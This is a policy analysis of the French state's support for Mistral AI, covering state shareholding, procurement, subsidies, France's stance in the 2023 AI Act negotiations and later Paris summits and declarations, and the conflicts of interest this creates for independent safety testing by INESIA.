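INESIA can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. For Mistral AI, France's leading developer of general-purpose models, the French state would need permission from a company that it funds, buys from and partly owns. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. It has since become France's national champion in AI, a company the state supports because it wants a strong domestic firm in the industry.

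### Public support for Mistral

Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has been a minority shareholder since Mistral's first funding round in June 2023, but most of the company's capital is private. Lecourrier.vn's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), an AFP news report, puts Mistral's value at more than €21 billion after it raised €3 billion in September 2026. Samsung led the round alongside the investment firm PSG Equity and Scaleup Europe, a fund launched by the European Commission. The chip companies ASML and Nvidia, already shareholders, invested more. Mistral's finance director said the three founders still controlled the company. In *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, Boero (2026) asks how French its capital still is, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors. Even if Mistral's management stays French, French public support for the company also benefits Samsung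 and Nvidia.

The French state is also a Mistral customer. In the foreword to *Faire de la France une puissance de l’IA* (Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle, 2025), the government's plan for the third phase of the national strategy, Prime Minister François Bayrou promised to use public purchasing to support French AI companies. The plan appeared on 6 February 2025, a week after INESIA's launch. By then the armed forces ministry, the employment agency France Travail and the nuclear research body CEA had formed partnerships with Mistral for secure systems that could handle sensitive work. According to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), the armed forces now use Mistral's technology to draft weapons contracts, plan naval missions and run a robotic unit called Pendragon.

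In June 2026, after a trial with 10,000 civil servants, the government began giving a chatbot based on Mistral's models to one million of its 2.6 million civil servants. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) reports an expected installation cost of about €700,000, or 70 cents per person. The contract is not exclusive, and it matters to Mistral mainly as a recommendation to other buyers, since the company is aiming for annual revenue of €1 billion.

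Other support goes to the whole industry. The third phase has four priorities: computing infrastructure, talent, wider use of AI, and trustworthy AI, which includes INESIA. For data centres, the government had identified 35 sites and offered large operators a tax reduction of €10.50 per megawatt-hour of electricity, subject to conditions including environmental performance. Heavy users with steady demand could also get €5.70 off network charges. The government planned to exempt data centres from the national public debate procedure and remove one level of court appeal, which it expected to save 9 to 18 months. Investors could write to the DGE for help. None of this ties Mistral to France, and the company is investing €1.2 billion in a data centre in Sweden.

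Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu added €655 million of public investment in June 2026 for computing power, research, businesses and industry. That is about 18 times the €36 million set aside for INESIA. A week earlier, the US government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, a restriction that lasted two weeks. Lecornu argued that France must not depend on partners who could cut off its access.

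### The AI Act negotiations of 2023

The main test of how this support affects regulation came before INESIA existed. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly regulated particular uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. By October, negotiators were discussing a compromise with light duties for most of these models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

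France, Germany and Italy rejected this approach at a meeting of national officials on 10 November, and the talks on foundation models broke down. Later that month the three governments proposed instead that developers follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing their models' capabilities and limitations, with no fines at first. Like France, Germany had a national champion to protect, Aleph Alpha.

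Mensch argued that the law should regulate products rather than models. He compared a model to a programming language: people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware, not C. If the law made companies that sell finished products responsible for safety, he said, those companies would choose reliable models, and developers would have to compete on safety. Heavy legal obligations on models, he argued, would favour large American firms, which could afford the lawyers.

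Critics answered that a company using somebody else's model cannot see the training data or fix a dangerous capability, so a law that regulated only uses would place the duty on the firms least able to meet it. The comparison with the programming language C is also weak, because a capable model may give its user knowledge of how to attack a network, which a programming language does not. Thierry Breton, the French EU commissioner in charge of the Act, accused Mistral of defending its business rather than the public interest.

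In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. France had failed to prevent binding rules but won significant concessions on the details. Developers of open models below the threshold were exempt from much of the documentation, and Mistral's models of the time were well below it. Developers could also still use codes of practice to show that they complied with the law. Days after the deal, President Macron still complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. France held out for further assurances until February 2024, when all the member states approved the text.

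Later that month Mistral released its most capable model as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Members of the European Parliament who had heard France defend Mistral as an independent European developer of open models felt misled. Such a small investment does not make Mistral a front for Microsoft, but the deal weakened the claim that lighter rules would mainly help Europe's independence.

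### Arthur Mensch, Cédric O and the AI Commission

Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022, later became an adviser to Mistral and one of its first shareholders. He paid a nominal sum for shares that press estimates valued at more than €20 million after Mistral's December 2023 funding round. During the AI Act talks, he warned that the law could kill the company.

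O and Mensch also sat on the AI Commission. Critics such as Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, objected to O's move from regulating technology to representing a company that wanted lighter rules. The French authority for transparency in public life had barred him for three years from lobbying his former departments and ministers he had served with. O said he had respected these limits. Mensch said people had misrepresented Mistral's position, and that the company supported rules on product safety.

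No public evidence shows that O broke the restrictions or changed the government's mind. France had its own reasons to protect Mistral, and Germany and Italy took the same position without him. The problem with the AI Commission is easier to establish, because two of its members, O and Mensch, had a stake in Mistral, which stood to gain from the Commission's proposals on investment, computing power and open models. There was a good case for hearing Mensch as a witness, since practitioners know things that civil servants do not, but making him and O members gave them a part in deciding what the state should fund.

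### From the Paris summit to the code of practice

In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and named it the AI Action Summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes talk of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". In hotels around the city, researchers and companies presented work on security threats, while the organisers confined discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. He also defended regulation, and eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* quotes him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

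Fifty-eight countries signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said it had concerns about national security and global governance.

Mistral's record on safety commitments was poor at this point. In Seoul, it and other developers had promised to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others published new commitments in the months before the summit. Wildeford questioned Mistral's absence in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*.

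Mistral took two positions in July 2025 that look inconsistent. Mensch signed an open letter in which dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. A week later Mistral became one of the first companies to commit to the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a chapter on safety and security and which Meta refused to sign. The two positions are compatible if Mistral mainly wanted predictable rules, since the code gave developers a clear way to comply, while many of the standards for high-risk systems did not yet exist. Signing the code also helped Mistral sell to cautious European customers.

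In November 2025 the French government also sought a delay, asking jointly with Germany for the rules on high-risk systems to be postponed by twelve months. The next day the European Commission proposed a delay of up to sixteen months. Missing standards were a fair reason to wait, but these rules covered particular uses of AI, which Mensch had said in 2023 were the right thing to regulate.

### Macron's turn to security in 2026

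At the G7 summit in June 2026, Macron spoke very differently about advanced AI. He urged democracies to regulate the most advanced systems together and asked the United States to share them, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*.

In September, the leaders of more than twenty countries called for advanced AI to stay under human control, with safety tests before deployment and independent evaluation. France did not sign, nor did the United Kingdom, Japan or India, but Germany, Spain and the Netherlands did. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* rightly cautions that a missing signature does not prove opposition.

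On 14 October Macron devoted a whole meeting of the defence council, where the president and senior ministers decide on military and security matters, to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, contrasts this with the slow progress of French cybersecurity law. Nearly two years after the EU's deadline, the National Assembly had still not debated in full session the bill on which companies' new security duties depended. The SGDSN, which jointly steers INESIA, is also the council's secretariat, so the institute can alert the president quickly if its tests find something alarming.

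Macron then brought together about fifty political leaders, researchers and company heads, in Paris and by video, for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers much that the 2025 summit had pushed aside, including loss of control and AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format.

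The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, among them Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

The promise on outside testing is weak. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practice, so a company can still refuse testing by INESIA. On open models, they only acknowledge the danger that users will remove safeguards, which matters for Mistral because it publishes many of its models. The Call sets no common limit on acceptable risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said it lacked teeth. It still clearly improves on the 2025 declaration, because companies signed it and it names specific practices that outsiders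 can ask them about.

Promotion of the industry continued at the same time. A week after the Call, La Lettre's *Sommet Adopt AI* (2026) reported plans for a private dinner where start-ups would pitch to forty senior military and civilian figures before an AI summit under Macron's patronage. On 2 December the president's office, the Élysée, published a second appeal, on competitiveness, titled *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). The same evening, its *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI.

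### Sovereignty, trust and the DGE's double role

Macron and Lecornu have both argued that a country without its own AI companies has little say over the technology. Such a country has fewer engineers who understand advanced models, cannot influence how developers train them, and may lose access when a foreign government objects. The American restriction of June 2026 strongly supports this argument. It also matters for safety, because a ban on foreign users could shut out INESIA's testers.

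Supporting Mistral would not solve that problem, however. Testers learn little about a more capable American model by testing a French one. To test the American model, France needs an agreement with its developer. The British institute obtained early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither is British. In the 2023 negotiations, France also had a strong voice on foundation models partly because it had Mistral, and it used that influence to argue against binding duties.

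Bayrou justified INESIA by arguing that testing creates the trust people need before they will use AI, which would mean that safety and industrial policy support each other. The Paris Call also links independent evaluation to adoption. The argument largely holds for reliability, since a lack of testing had already held back adoption in the first phase of the national strategy. It is much weaker for dangers to people who are not customers. A company that buys a model to summarise contracts gains nothing from learning that the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, and the developer may lose time and sales if a tester finds out.

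Public purchasing could make support for Mistral more compatible with safety oversight. A customer can ask for access that INESIA has no legal power to demand, so the government could have made INESIA's tests a condition of giving a million civil servants access to Mistral's models. The 2025 plan instead called for measuring the time saved, the cost and the efficiency of such tools.

The opposing view is that a state will not be strict with a company it promotes. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blames national self-interest for turning a safety meeting into a showcase for Mistral and other French firms. Even without corruption, officials at the DGE, given its industrial role, will naturally notice the downside of a damaging test result sooner than the benefit. They also have a say in which risks INESIA studies first. Private testers have ties to the industry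 too. Giskard, a French evaluation firm that INESIA might work with, is Mistral's partner in a state-funded project to train models on the national library's collections.

The record supports this view more strongly on rule-making, where France worked to weaken or delay duties in 2023 and again in 2025, than on enforcement. The DGE cannot excuse Mistral from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models because the European Commission enforces them. However, a fund launched by the Commission is now also a Mistral shareholder. Within INESIA, the SGDSN can challenge the DGE, and its security mandate gives it good reason to want to learn about problems early, especially in models that the armed forces use.

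There is no public evidence that the DGE has softened or blocked a test, but there is also little that could clear it, since ANSSI named no models in its account of INESIA's first results. France could settle much of the doubt by keeping its Paris Call promise and publishing Mistral's results in the same format as other developers'.
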